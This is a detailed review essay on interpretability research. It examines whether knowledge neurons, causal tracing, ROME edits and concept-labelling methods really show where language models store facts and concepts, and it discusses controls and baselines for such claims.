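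In the fifth test, switching off Gemma's nine H-neurons lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off MedGemma's seven lowered its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons in the same layers. But they list the random baselines as 0.482 and 0.504. If these are accuracies, like the neighbouring figures, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma, twice the size of the H-neurons' effect there.

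It's also unclear what a fall in accuracy means here. If the neurons make a model guess instead of admitting ignorance, switching them off should produce more refusals, which count as wrong answers. But general damage to the model would lower accuracy too. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for such damage, and they didn't repeat the experiments on over-compliance. Their labels also differ from the original ones by Gao and colleagues, who left refusals out of the hallucinated group. The new study's rules appear to count a question as hallucinated even if the model refused to answer it all ten times.

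Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-neurons are useful for detecting hallucinations but are not the only location for hallucinations. This conclusion fits their first three tests well. They acknowledge as a limitation that they studied only two closely related models, each with 4 billion parameters.

The largest model in any of these studies is Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues tested it alongside Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 3 models and MedGemma, from 2025, are among the newest. QRNCA and the method of Yu and Ananiadou, which both trace individual answers, have results only for models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

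## Whether a large effect shows where a fact is stored

Switching off about four neurons in BERT lowers the probability of a correct factual answer by 29% on average, as Dai and colleagues found. It is tempting to conclude that BERT keeps the fact in those neurons. Written out in full, the argument would go like this:

1. A few neurons have a strong effect on the answer.
2. The effect is specific to the fact.
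3. The same neurons have this effect however the prompt expresses the fact.
4. Editing the neurons changes the fact.
5. Therefore, the model stores the fact in those neurons.

Dai and colleagues are more careful, and mostly say that their method identifies neurons that *express* a fact. They offer storage in the MLP layers as a hypothesis. Later papers often drop this distinction. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a "knowledge neuron thesis" in which knowledge neurons are the units that store facts. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who developed QRNCA.) Researchers have since tested all four premises, mostly on larger models than BERT.

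### How many neurons, and whether the model needs them

The number of neurons found per fact depends partly on the threshold in Dai and colleagues' filter. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues reran the search on BERT with the threshold at its starting value, which requires a neuron to pass on 70% of a fact's prompts. The average ranged from 0.17 neurons per fact for one relation to 29 for another, and only 14 of the 34 relations fell within Dai and colleagues' chosen range of two to five.

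In LLaMA-2-7B, 12 of the 34 relations averaged less than one neuron per fact at the same starting value, so some facts had no neuron that passed.

The effect in BERT is still real, because selecting about four neurons out of 36,864 can't by itself make those neurons matter.

A neuron can also contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, describe a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Switching off either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 barely changes the probability of the answer, but switching off all five lowers it sharply. They call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. They distinguish this from redundancy because each neuron may also help with other facts, so deleting it could still do damage.

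Their definition has two conditions. Let $P$ be the normal probability of the answer and $P_{-S}$ the probability with the neurons in $S$ switched off. A set $D$ is degenerate if

$$P-P_{-S}\le T_{\text{low}}\ \text{ for every smaller set } S \text{ within } D,\qquad P-P_{-D}>T_{\text{high}}$$

where $T_{\text{low}}$ and $T_{\text{high}}$ are thresholds that the researcher picks. Testing every combination of ten neurons would take 1,023 ablations, so they look only for pairs. They first discard any neuron that matters on its own, then switch off the remaining neurons two at a time, which takes at most 45 more ablations. This shortcut can miss larger groups, possibly including the five neurons in their own example.

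Chen, Cao and colleagues take the pattern as proof that the neurons store the same fact, but the test does not prove this. Any two neurons will meet both conditions if either one alone can push the probability close to its maximum. For example, one might promote "Dublin" because the prompt mentions Ireland, and the other because the sentence calls for a capital city, without either storing the fact.

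Still, backup neurons make the first premise harder to state, because if two groups of neurons can each produce the answer, a search that returns one group hasn't found the only place where the fact is stored.

### Neurons for singular and plural

The second premise is that the effect is specific to the fact. Some tests of Dai and colleagues' neurons support this, since facts with different relations shared almost none of them. Niu and colleagues asked whether the same search would also find neurons for something that isn't a fact.

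They chose grammatical number and used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", where only one is grammatical. In this pair, they blanked out "those" and treated it as the correct answer. In place of facts, they used 283 combinations of a determiner (this, that, these or those) and a noun. They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences to produce its prompts, then ran Dai and colleagues' search on BERT with the same settings.

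Two neurons stood out. One, in the tenth layer, passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". The other, in the eleventh layer, passed for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of the combinations with "that" (an appendix gives 88% and 81%), and none of the plural ones.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had never used. Most singular words became more likely. The probability of "scattered" also fell significantly. That word occurs more often with plural nouns but isn't itself plural, since "scattered rioting" is good English. "Any" and "all" showed a similar bias, although the changes were smaller. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that this only resembles a grammatical rule for number.

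The intervention also rarely changed which word BERT ranked higher. It roughly tripled the probability of "that" and cut the probability of "those" by about 60%, which shifted the odds between them about eightfold. That reverses the ranking only if the grammatical word was less than eight times as likely as the other. BERT ranked the grammatical word higher in all of the pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. In three similar sets of sentences, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 points.

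These neurons look just like knowledge neurons by the usual measures, so a researcher who saw only the search results couldn't tell whether they reflected a fact or a grammatical pattern. Both kinds are concentrated in BERT's top layers. Niu and colleagues measured how similar the attribution scores are from one prompt to the next, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Their grammar sets scored between 0.55 and 0.67, which falls within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for the factual relations.

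A fair reply is that a memory can hold both grammar and facts, so finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that there are none for facts. In Dai and colleagues' examples, the neurons for Ireland's capital also seemed to respond to more than word co-occurrence, since they were most active when the text called Dublin the capital. Grammar is easier to check, because a researcher can list the words a plural neuron *should* affect and look for exceptions like "scattered". It is much less clear what such a list would contain for a fact about Ireland.

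### The same fact in other words

If a neuron stores a fact, it should matter however a prompt words the question. Dai and colleagues' filter can't test this, because it keeps the neurons that many wordings share and throws away the rest. Chen, Cao and colleagues instead ran the search on each wording separately and compared the lists, using GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. Their consistency score for a fact is

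$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for at least one wording}}$$

Suppose the search returns neurons 1, 2 and 3 for the first wording, 2 and 4 for the second, and 5 and 6 for the third. Of these six neurons, only neuron 2 appears for more than one wording, so the score is 1/6, or 0.17. This measure is lenient, since the score would be zero if a neuron had to appear for all three wordings.

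They split the facts into "consistent" and "inconsistent" ones at a fixed threshold and repeated this with three attribution methods. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the threshold, so the average scores are more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b averaged only 0.16, which means that 84% of the neurons found for a typical consistent fact appeared for just one wording. The inconsistent facts averaged 0.03.

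Chen, Cao and colleagues also report a statistical test showing that the two groups have very different scores. The test adds nothing, because they had used those scores to make the groups.

Could the low scores just be noise? The search might return a partly random list each time, even if all the wordings depend on the same neurons. The three methods don't rule this out, since they are all variants of integrated gradients and could share the same errors. A second experiment does better. For each fact, Chen, Cao and colleagues took the neurons for one wording, set their weights to zero, and checked whether the model had lost the fact under that wording and under the others. They then repeated the erasure with the neurons for all the wordings combined. Higher scores mean more successful erasure:

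| Model | Facts | Same wording | Other wordings | Other wordings, all neurons combined | Rise in perplexity, all neurons combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 12% |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 202% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Consistent | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 8% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 150% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 18% |
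| LLaMA3-8b | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 105% |

If every wording depended on the same neurons, erasing those that matter for one wording would damage the others about equally. This is roughly what happened for the consistent facts. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasure scored 0.34 on the original wording but only 0.04 on the rest, a gap that noise alone is unlikely to produce. Erasing the neurons for every wording removed more of these facts, but it also doubled or tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so it damaged far more than one fact.

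Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that knowledge neurons are often tied to the particular wording of a query rather than to the fact. They argue that the attention layers select which neurons respond to a given prompt. They used this idea to design an editing method that improved erasure in LLaMA3-8b by 8% and 9% over two baselines.

Some neurons do work across wordings, and even across languages, which supports the third premise. In their earlier paper, Chen, Cao and colleagues searched two multilingual models for neurons that appear on the list for the same fact in every language. They report that a single edit to these neurons changes the fact in several languages. So the premise seems to hold for some facts but fail for many others, and the proportion of failures was highest in the newest model.

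### Causal tracing and ROME

The fourth premise is about editing, and most of the evidence on it concerns a different pair of methods, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing looks for the parts of a model that carry a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites the fact. Both work on whole layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs of the model:

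1. Run the prompt normally and save every layer's output at every token. In this example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the output of one layer at one token with the saved output from the first run. See how much of the probability returns.

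The score for that layer and token is the share of the lost probability that the replacement recovers:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}}-P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the replacement brings the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. In practice, researchers replace the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so a high score points to that group of layers rather than any single layer.

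Ablation sets a neuron to zero to test whether the model needs it. Causal tracing instead tests whether restoring one part of the model is enough to recover the answer when information about the subject is missing. The results could differ if two neurons back each other up, since restoring either one could recover the answer but zeroing only one could leave it unchanged.

Meng and colleagues found that MLP effects were largest, on average, in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le", the last piece of "Needle"). They proposed that an MLP layer retrieves the fact there and that attention later copies it to the end of the sentence. Dai and colleagues had found their neurons in the top layers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models differ and Dai and colleagues scored only the neurons at the blank. But people have used both results as evidence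 of where facts are stored, and the results suggest different layers.

Niu and colleagues found that the separation between the MLP and attention stages isn't consistent. The two stages weren't clearly separate when they traced grammatical choices in GPT-2 XL. For subject-verb agreement, the strongest MLP effects came in layers 30–35, after the strongest attention effects at around layer 25. Some traces for facts also lacked the two-stage pattern, and the average over many facts also showed a weaker MLP effect in the late layers.

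ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP layer, the matrix $V$ whose rows are the neurons' value vectors. Let $a$ be the row of activations at the last subject token, so the layer's output there is $aV$. ROME first looks for an output $o$ that would make the model give the new answer, then changes $V$ so that the layer produces it. The simplest change that does this is

$$V' = V+\frac{a^{\top}(o-aV)}{aa^{\top}}$$

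Multiplying both sides by $a$ confirms that $aV'=o$. The actual method also uses statistics from a larger body of text to limit the effect on other subjects.

The formula explains a lot about how these edits behave. At another token with activations $b$, the layer's output changes by

$$\frac{b\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,(o-aV)$$

A token gets most of the change if its activations closely resemble those for the edited subject, and almost none if they are unrelated. The formula also changes the value vector of every neuron with a nonzero activation, in proportion to that activation. ROME spreads its edit over many neurons, so its success isn't evidence that only a few neurons hold the fact.

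### Edits that don't carry over

ROME almost always changes the answer to the prompt it edits. Niu and colleagues tested whether the change extends to other ways of stating the same thing. They changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, and the edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when the sentence began with "Ottawa", it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. In another example, they edited a model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

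They then ran two larger tests. The *symmetry* test edits a country's capital and checks the reverse relation. After the edit above, the model should be more likely to complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" than with "Italy". The *synonym* test edits a person's field of work and checks their occupation. If the field changes from philosophy to linguistics, the model should be more likely to answer "linguist" than "philosopher".

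| Model | Relation | Edits that worked on the edited prompt | Test | Edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.8% | Synonym | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.4% | Symmetry | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.8% | Symmetry | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Capital of | 100% | Symmetry | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Capital | 100% | Symmetry | 33.6% |

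Niu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yao and colleagues, who tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers about what follows from that fact. If an edit changes the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also give Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. Edited models answered about 50% of such questions correctly, compared with 90% of simple rewordings.

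The symmetry test is harsher than it looks because it requires the model to lose a second, correct fact that nobody edited, namely that Rome is the capital of Italy. The synonym test compares only two words, and Niu and colleagues don't give the unedited model's score, so it is hard to say how much effect the edits had on that test.

A defender of storage could explain the failures by saying that a model might hold "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two associations in two places. Editing one would then leave the other unchanged, as the ROME formula predicts if "Canada" and "Ottawa" produce different activations. The model would still be storing something, but it would be narrower than a fact. Niu and colleagues similarly argue that MLP layers hold patterns of "token expression" and not knowledge. The disagreement is partly about whether an association that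 works in only one direction counts as knowledge.

### Editing where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues tested the fourth premise more directly. If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, then editing should work best in the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, edited the fact with ROME at each of those layers, and compared the size of the effect with the success of the edit.

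Each edit's score was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the average was 99%. Facts with the strongest tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Which layer was edited explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

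These percentages exaggerate the result. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is between the last layer and the others, which left very little for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals: erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt like the one in causal tracing. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for the tracing effect to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with the noisy prompts, where the edit most closely resembles the trace, but even there, picking an early to middle layer regardless of the trace worked better.

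This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because if a successful edit showed where a model stores a fact, GPT-J would have to store each fact in nearly every layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute, since each layer adds to the same running total. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

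The forum post *But is it really in Rome* takes a similar view, based on MEMIT, the follow-up to ROME. MEMIT edits several layers and gets better results, which the post treats as a sign that the knowledge isn't in any single layer.

Editing the knowledge neurons themselves has the opposite problem, because it often fails. Dai and colleagues managed to install the intended answer for 34.4% of facts in BERT. Niu and colleagues quote results from Yao and colleagues for two other models on two datasets of facts:

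| Model | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 22.51% | 47.86% |
| GPT-J | 11.34% | 1.66% |

The method that targets a few neurons doesn't change facts reliably. The other method does, but it works almost anywhere in the model. Neither result supports the argument that a large effect shows where a fact is stored.

A successful rewrite is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, since writing a new answer into any strongly active neuron can change the output. Erasing a fact avoids this problem because it adds no new answer. But tracing predicted the success of erasure hardly any better than it predicted the success of rewriting.

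How far this result applies to knowledge neurons is uncertain, because Hase and colleagues studied layers, not single neurons, and didn't test Dai and colleagues' attribution scores. They got the same result with a second way of localising facts, which sets a layer's output to zero, and with a second dataset and a second model, GPT2-XL. They used only short English prompts and caution that larger models may behave differently.

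### Effects without storage

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A counterexample is an imaginary model with two neurons in a row. The early neuron is active when a prompt asks for Ireland's capital, and its value vector is an arbitrary code. The late neuron's key matches that code, and its value vector is the word vector for "Dublin". No other part of the model contains information about Dublin.

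| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch off the early neuron | The model loses the answer |
| Switch off the late neuron | The model loses the answer |
| Make the early neuron write the code for another city | The model names the other city |
| Make the late neuron write another city's word vector | The model names the other city |

Each neuron alone has a strong effect that is specific to this fact, works for every wording, and allows an edit. By the argument at the start, the model therefore stores the fact in the early neuron and also in the late one. But neither neuron links Ireland to Dublin without the other, so if anything holds the fact, it is the pair. The early neuron contains nothing about Dublin, and the late one would respond to the same code if it came from a prompt about Norway.

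Real models seem to contain such chains. Yu and Ananiadou found neurons that promote an answer and earlier neurons that activate them. If the early neuron acts at the word "Ireland", Dai and colleagues' search would find only the late one, because it tests neurons only at the blank. The late neuron would then appear to store the whole fact.

This is a problem for the word "stored", but it doesn't undermine the causal finding. Dai and colleagues' ablations show something true about how the unedited model produces its answer, even if a researcher could also edit other places. Niu and colleagues, who reject the thesis, grant that information is concentrated in the neurons, but say that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model". Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, but that turns out to be a different question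 from where to intervene.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of how a model works may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree, blaming the narrow focus on MLP weights, and expect better control once researchers study the whole path to an answer, including attention. The disagreement may be small, since Hase and colleagues also consider it unlikely that interpretability will *never* help with editing.

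## What fixing the concepts in advance assumes

The searches of Mu and Andreas and of Dai and colleagues both start from a target that someone has chosen. To read the result as "this neuron encodes this concept", the researcher has to assume four things:

1. The list contains what the neuron encodes.
2. A single neuron is the right unit to label.
3. The labels separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it.
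4. The best match on the list is a good match.

All four can fail, and the label looks the same whether they hold or not.

### Concepts missing from the list

In the image model that Mu and Andreas studied, the best single label for unit 106 is "bullring". Its IoU is only 0.05, but this is above Bau and colleagues' cut-off of 0.04, so their method would count the neuron as a bullring detector. When the label could be a formula of up to ten concepts, it grew to include volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and several other sports grounds, and the IoU rose to 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports fields in general, and the single-label search had picked the kind of field that fitted best.

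In that case, the list had enough related entries to piece the concept together. Another neuron got the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three seemingly unrelated things that all have vertical rails in the pictures. The data set has no label for vertical rails. A person had to notice them because, as Mu and Andreas write, a feature missing from the annotated data "cannot appear in an explanation".

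Such cases are fairly common. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random neurons and judged that 88 had learned something meaningful. For 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection with one another, even though the images did.

A low IoU doesn't show that a concept is missing from the list. Mu and Andreas suggest three possible reasons why their formulas leave some of a neuron's behaviour unexplained: noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron, and missing concepts. All three lower the IoU, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

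For factual searches, the list consists of the relations and one-word answers that the researcher tests. Dai and colleagues' search can return neurons for Dublin as Ireland's capital, but it can't show that a neuron promotes capital cities in general, because that isn't a fact on the list. One neuron that turned up for both Baku and Vienna may promote capital cities in this way. Niu and colleagues found neurons for grammatical number only because they gave the same search a target that wasn't a fact.

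One remedy is to work in a domain where the list can be complete. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, searched OpenCoder, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to parts of Python. The list had 206 entries, covering every element of Python's grammar that appears as its own text, such as the `for` loop, and every built-in name, such as `len`. After technical exclusions, 169 were left.

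English has no such inventory. Even in Python, Wilam found that the constructs sharing the most neurons grouped by whether they were grammar elements or built-in names, but not by the textbook distinction between statements and expressions. The `del` statement shared many neurons with the function `delattr`, which does a similar job. Their names are also spelled similarly, so it's hard to say which similarity explains the overlap.

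### Neurons with several meanings

The other 40 neurons in Mu and Andreas's sample, or 31%, were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in the network contributes to the label "clean room" but also detects ice and igloos.

A formula can describe a polysemantic neuron by joining its meanings with OR, which a single label can't do. But the formula doesn't show whether the neuron has several meanings. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like three meanings until someone notices that all three objects have rails. The 31% may therefore include neurons whose common property nobody noticed. It could also be too low, because some of the "meaningful" neurons may respond to other things that aren't on the list.

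The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains polysemantic neurons by *superposition*, in which a model represents a very large number of concepts with different combinations of neurons. With two neurons, for example, one concept could activate the first, another the second, and a third could activate both. Each neuron then responds to two concepts, and nobody can recognise the third concept by looking at only one neuron.

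How much this matters depends on the concept. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used probing classifiers and found that information about verbs is spread over many neurons, while information about interjections such as "oh" is concentrated in fewer. Labelling single neurons could therefore work for some concepts on a list and fail for others. In OpenCoder, the neurons that respond most to `for` loops are spread across all 24 layers, and many of them also respond strongly to other constructs.

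There is also some doubt about whether neurons are special. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 neurons in BERT's final-layer output for a marker at the start of each sentence. They compared 25 of these neurons with 33 random directions in the same space. For each neuron or direction, they showed two annotators the ten sentences with the highest values and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. Both annotators saw one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions.

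This is the opposite of Bau and colleagues' result for an image network, where rotating the axes destroyed most of the labels. The difference may arise because the image network applies ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives the individual axes a special role. BERT applies no such nonlinearity to the outputs that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. But it does apply one to each MLP neuron, so their result may not extend to the neurons that Dai and colleagues searched.

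### One neuron and three datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their result an illusion because the patterns changed with the text. Neuron 221 shows this most clearly:

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and described an event |
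| Novels | They described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The model was the same each time. A researcher who had used only the Quora questions would have called neuron 221 a song neuron. Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Two features of how BERT arranges sentences explain the illusion. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's output, so each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Within a region, sentences on the same topic lie close together. The ten sentences furthest in some direction are therefore often close together and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. A few odd sentences also recur, such as a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained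 when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

Some links between neurons and words did hold in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. In any one dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four. That is still far more than would pass all four by chance, but a researcher with one dataset couldn't tell these pairs from the others that passed.

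The annotators had no list of concepts, but a list wouldn't have solved the problem, because overlap scores also depend on the text used. Mu and Andreas scored their text neurons only on SNLI, where "nobody" is closely tied to the contradiction label. A neuron that responds to flat denials of any kind could score nearly as well for "nobody" as one that responds only to the word, and their list includes the word but not flat denials.

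*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular next token are less prone to this illusion. It also draws the top examples for each neuron from at least two kinds of text, but concedes that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one kind, such as ordinary prose but not code.

A stronger remedy is to write inputs in which the concept and its usual companions come apart. For the `for` loop, Wilam generated one set of prompts with loops (set A) and another in which the word "for" appears in some other role, such as in a comment or a name (set B). Leaving out a correction for position, each neuron's score is

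$$p_n=\frac{\bar a_n^{A}-\bar a_n^{B}}{\sigma_n}$$

where $\bar a_n^{A}$ and $\bar a_n^{B}$ are its average activations on the two sets and $\sigma_n$ is how much its activation normally varies on ordinary code. If a neuron averages 1.4 on loops and 0.4 on other uses of "for", and normally varies by 0.5, its score is 2. A neuron that responds to the word in any role scores zero. Wilam calls the scores of all 147,456 neurons the *profile* of the construct, and the 5% with the highest scores its *carriers*.

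The carriers show how hard it is to give such neurons a simple label:

| Carrier sets compared | Share of carriers in common |
|---|---|
| Two random sets | 5% |
| `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) | 25–27% |
| `for` in an indented loop and in an unindented one, which the model reads as different tokens | 49% |
| The same construct, with newly generated prompts | 87% |

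The loop and the comprehension don't share most of the neurons that carry them, so "the word *for*" would be an inaccurate label for those neurons. "A loop" would be inaccurate too, because indented and unindented loops don't share most of their neurons either. The comparison between the loop and the comprehension isn't entirely neutral, though, because the loop profile already subtracts the response to "for" in comprehensions.

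Even these purpose-built prompts didn't fully isolate the concept. Loops tend to appear near certain other statements, and Wilam tried to include those statements equally often in both sets of prompts. For the eight constructs where this could be checked, the largest differences in frequency ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points, above the design's limit of 15. Correcting the difference in the `for` prompts changed that construct's profile about three times as much as generating new prompts did. This problem is likely to be larger in ordinary text, where nobody controls what appears near a word.

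### A search always returns a winner

Every list of scores has a highest one, even if all the scores are poor. A researcher therefore needs to know how high the best score would be if there were nothing to find.

One way to find out is to shuffle the labels, so that each concept applies to as many inputs as before, but to random ones. For the made-up neuron in the earlier example, "sleeping" had an IoU of 0.18. After shuffling, the neuron would be active on about 12 of the 200 pairs labelled "sleeping" instead of 120, and the IoU would fall to 0.015.

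However, the real score should be compared with that of the concept the search would choose from the shuffled labels, rather than with the 0.015 for "sleeping". The search would choose a concept that holds almost everywhere, such as "contains a noun", which scores about 0.06 for this neuron. So the best label in real data scores three times, rather than twelve times, as high as the best label in shuffled data.

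The same reasoning applies to published scores, such as the IoU of 0.118 for Mu and Andreas's word-overlap neuron. If the neuron is active on 5% of pairs, the minimum they allowed, that score is more than twice what a search would find in shuffled labels. If it is active on 12%, a search of shuffled labels would find a score just as high.

People also see patterns in random data. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in sets of ten randomly chosen sentences without telling the annotators which ones they were. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and one of the two did in another 38%. The 80% for neurons is well above this, but without the random sets it would have been hard to tell how many of those patterns were imagined.

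Antverg and Belinkov ran a related control on probing classifiers. They gave every word a random label and trained the same classifiers to predict these labels. A classifier that does well at this is memorising words, so its success at predicting tense or gender is weaker evidence that the neurons encode those properties. Of their two classifiers, the one that assumes activations follow a bell curve memorised more than the simple linear one.

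They also tested each ranking of neurons against a random ranking and against the same ranking in reverse. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, all the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones. In the rest, one classifier did better with random neurons, or even with the supposedly worst ones, than the other did with its own best neurons. High accuracy can therefore come from a good classifier rather than a good choice of neurons. When they kept the classifier the same, the proper rankings usually did better.

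Untrained networks provide a third control. La Rosa and colleagues' search gave generic colour labels to neurons in networks that had learned nothing. Wilam ran the full procedure on two copies of OpenCoder with random weights and compared the profiles from two separately generated sets of prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the profiles agreed at 0.98–0.99 in the trained model and at about 0.71 in the untrained copies. Without the untrained copies for comparison, 0.71 might seem like good evidence of a real concept. Response strength separates the trained model (49–69) from the untrained copies (about 6) more clearly.

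Wilam also requires a profile to pass two tests before anyone interprets it. The first shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the second compares two halves of the same set, which should not differ. These tests build on a check that Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2025, which corrupts the labels to test the scores researchers use for neuron explanations. All 31 constructs that Wilam tested passed both, and each real profile was at least six times as large as nearly all of the profiles from the tests.

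Passing these controls shows that a response is real, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Wilam set the carriers to zero in prompts where Python's grammar determines the next token. For the typical construct, the probability of the correct token fell to about two thirds of what it was when an equal number of random neurons were removed instead. For 14 of 16 constructs, the effect was larger than the average effect of removing random neurons.

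These controls are unusually thorough, but they cover only one small code model, and Wilam lists testing a second model as work still to be done. The method also keeps the top 5% of neurons for every construct, so it always returns 7,373 carriers. That number is a choice, as was the number of knowledge neurons per fact in Dai and colleagues' work.

### Letting a language model write the label

If the list is the problem, why not get rid of it? Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a free description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method works like this:

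1. Collect passages that strongly activate the neuron.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens in these passages with the neuron's activation next to each, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and a passage, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This can produce labels that nobody thought of in advance, such as "vertical rails". But most descriptions scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf count about 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a count of about 1,700, still under 0.6% of the total.

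Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of these top descriptions. For each one, they had another language model list words and phrases that fit the description. They put these into sentences and checked whether they activated the neuron. They then searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

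Pairing the descriptions with random neurons as a control lowered the F1 score from 0.56 to zero, so the descriptions do contain some information about their neurons. Another control was less encouraging. Training a small classifier on 16 neurons with similar descriptions raised F1 to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

Descriptions with scores above 0.8 can be wrong so often because the score uses just ten passages, five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

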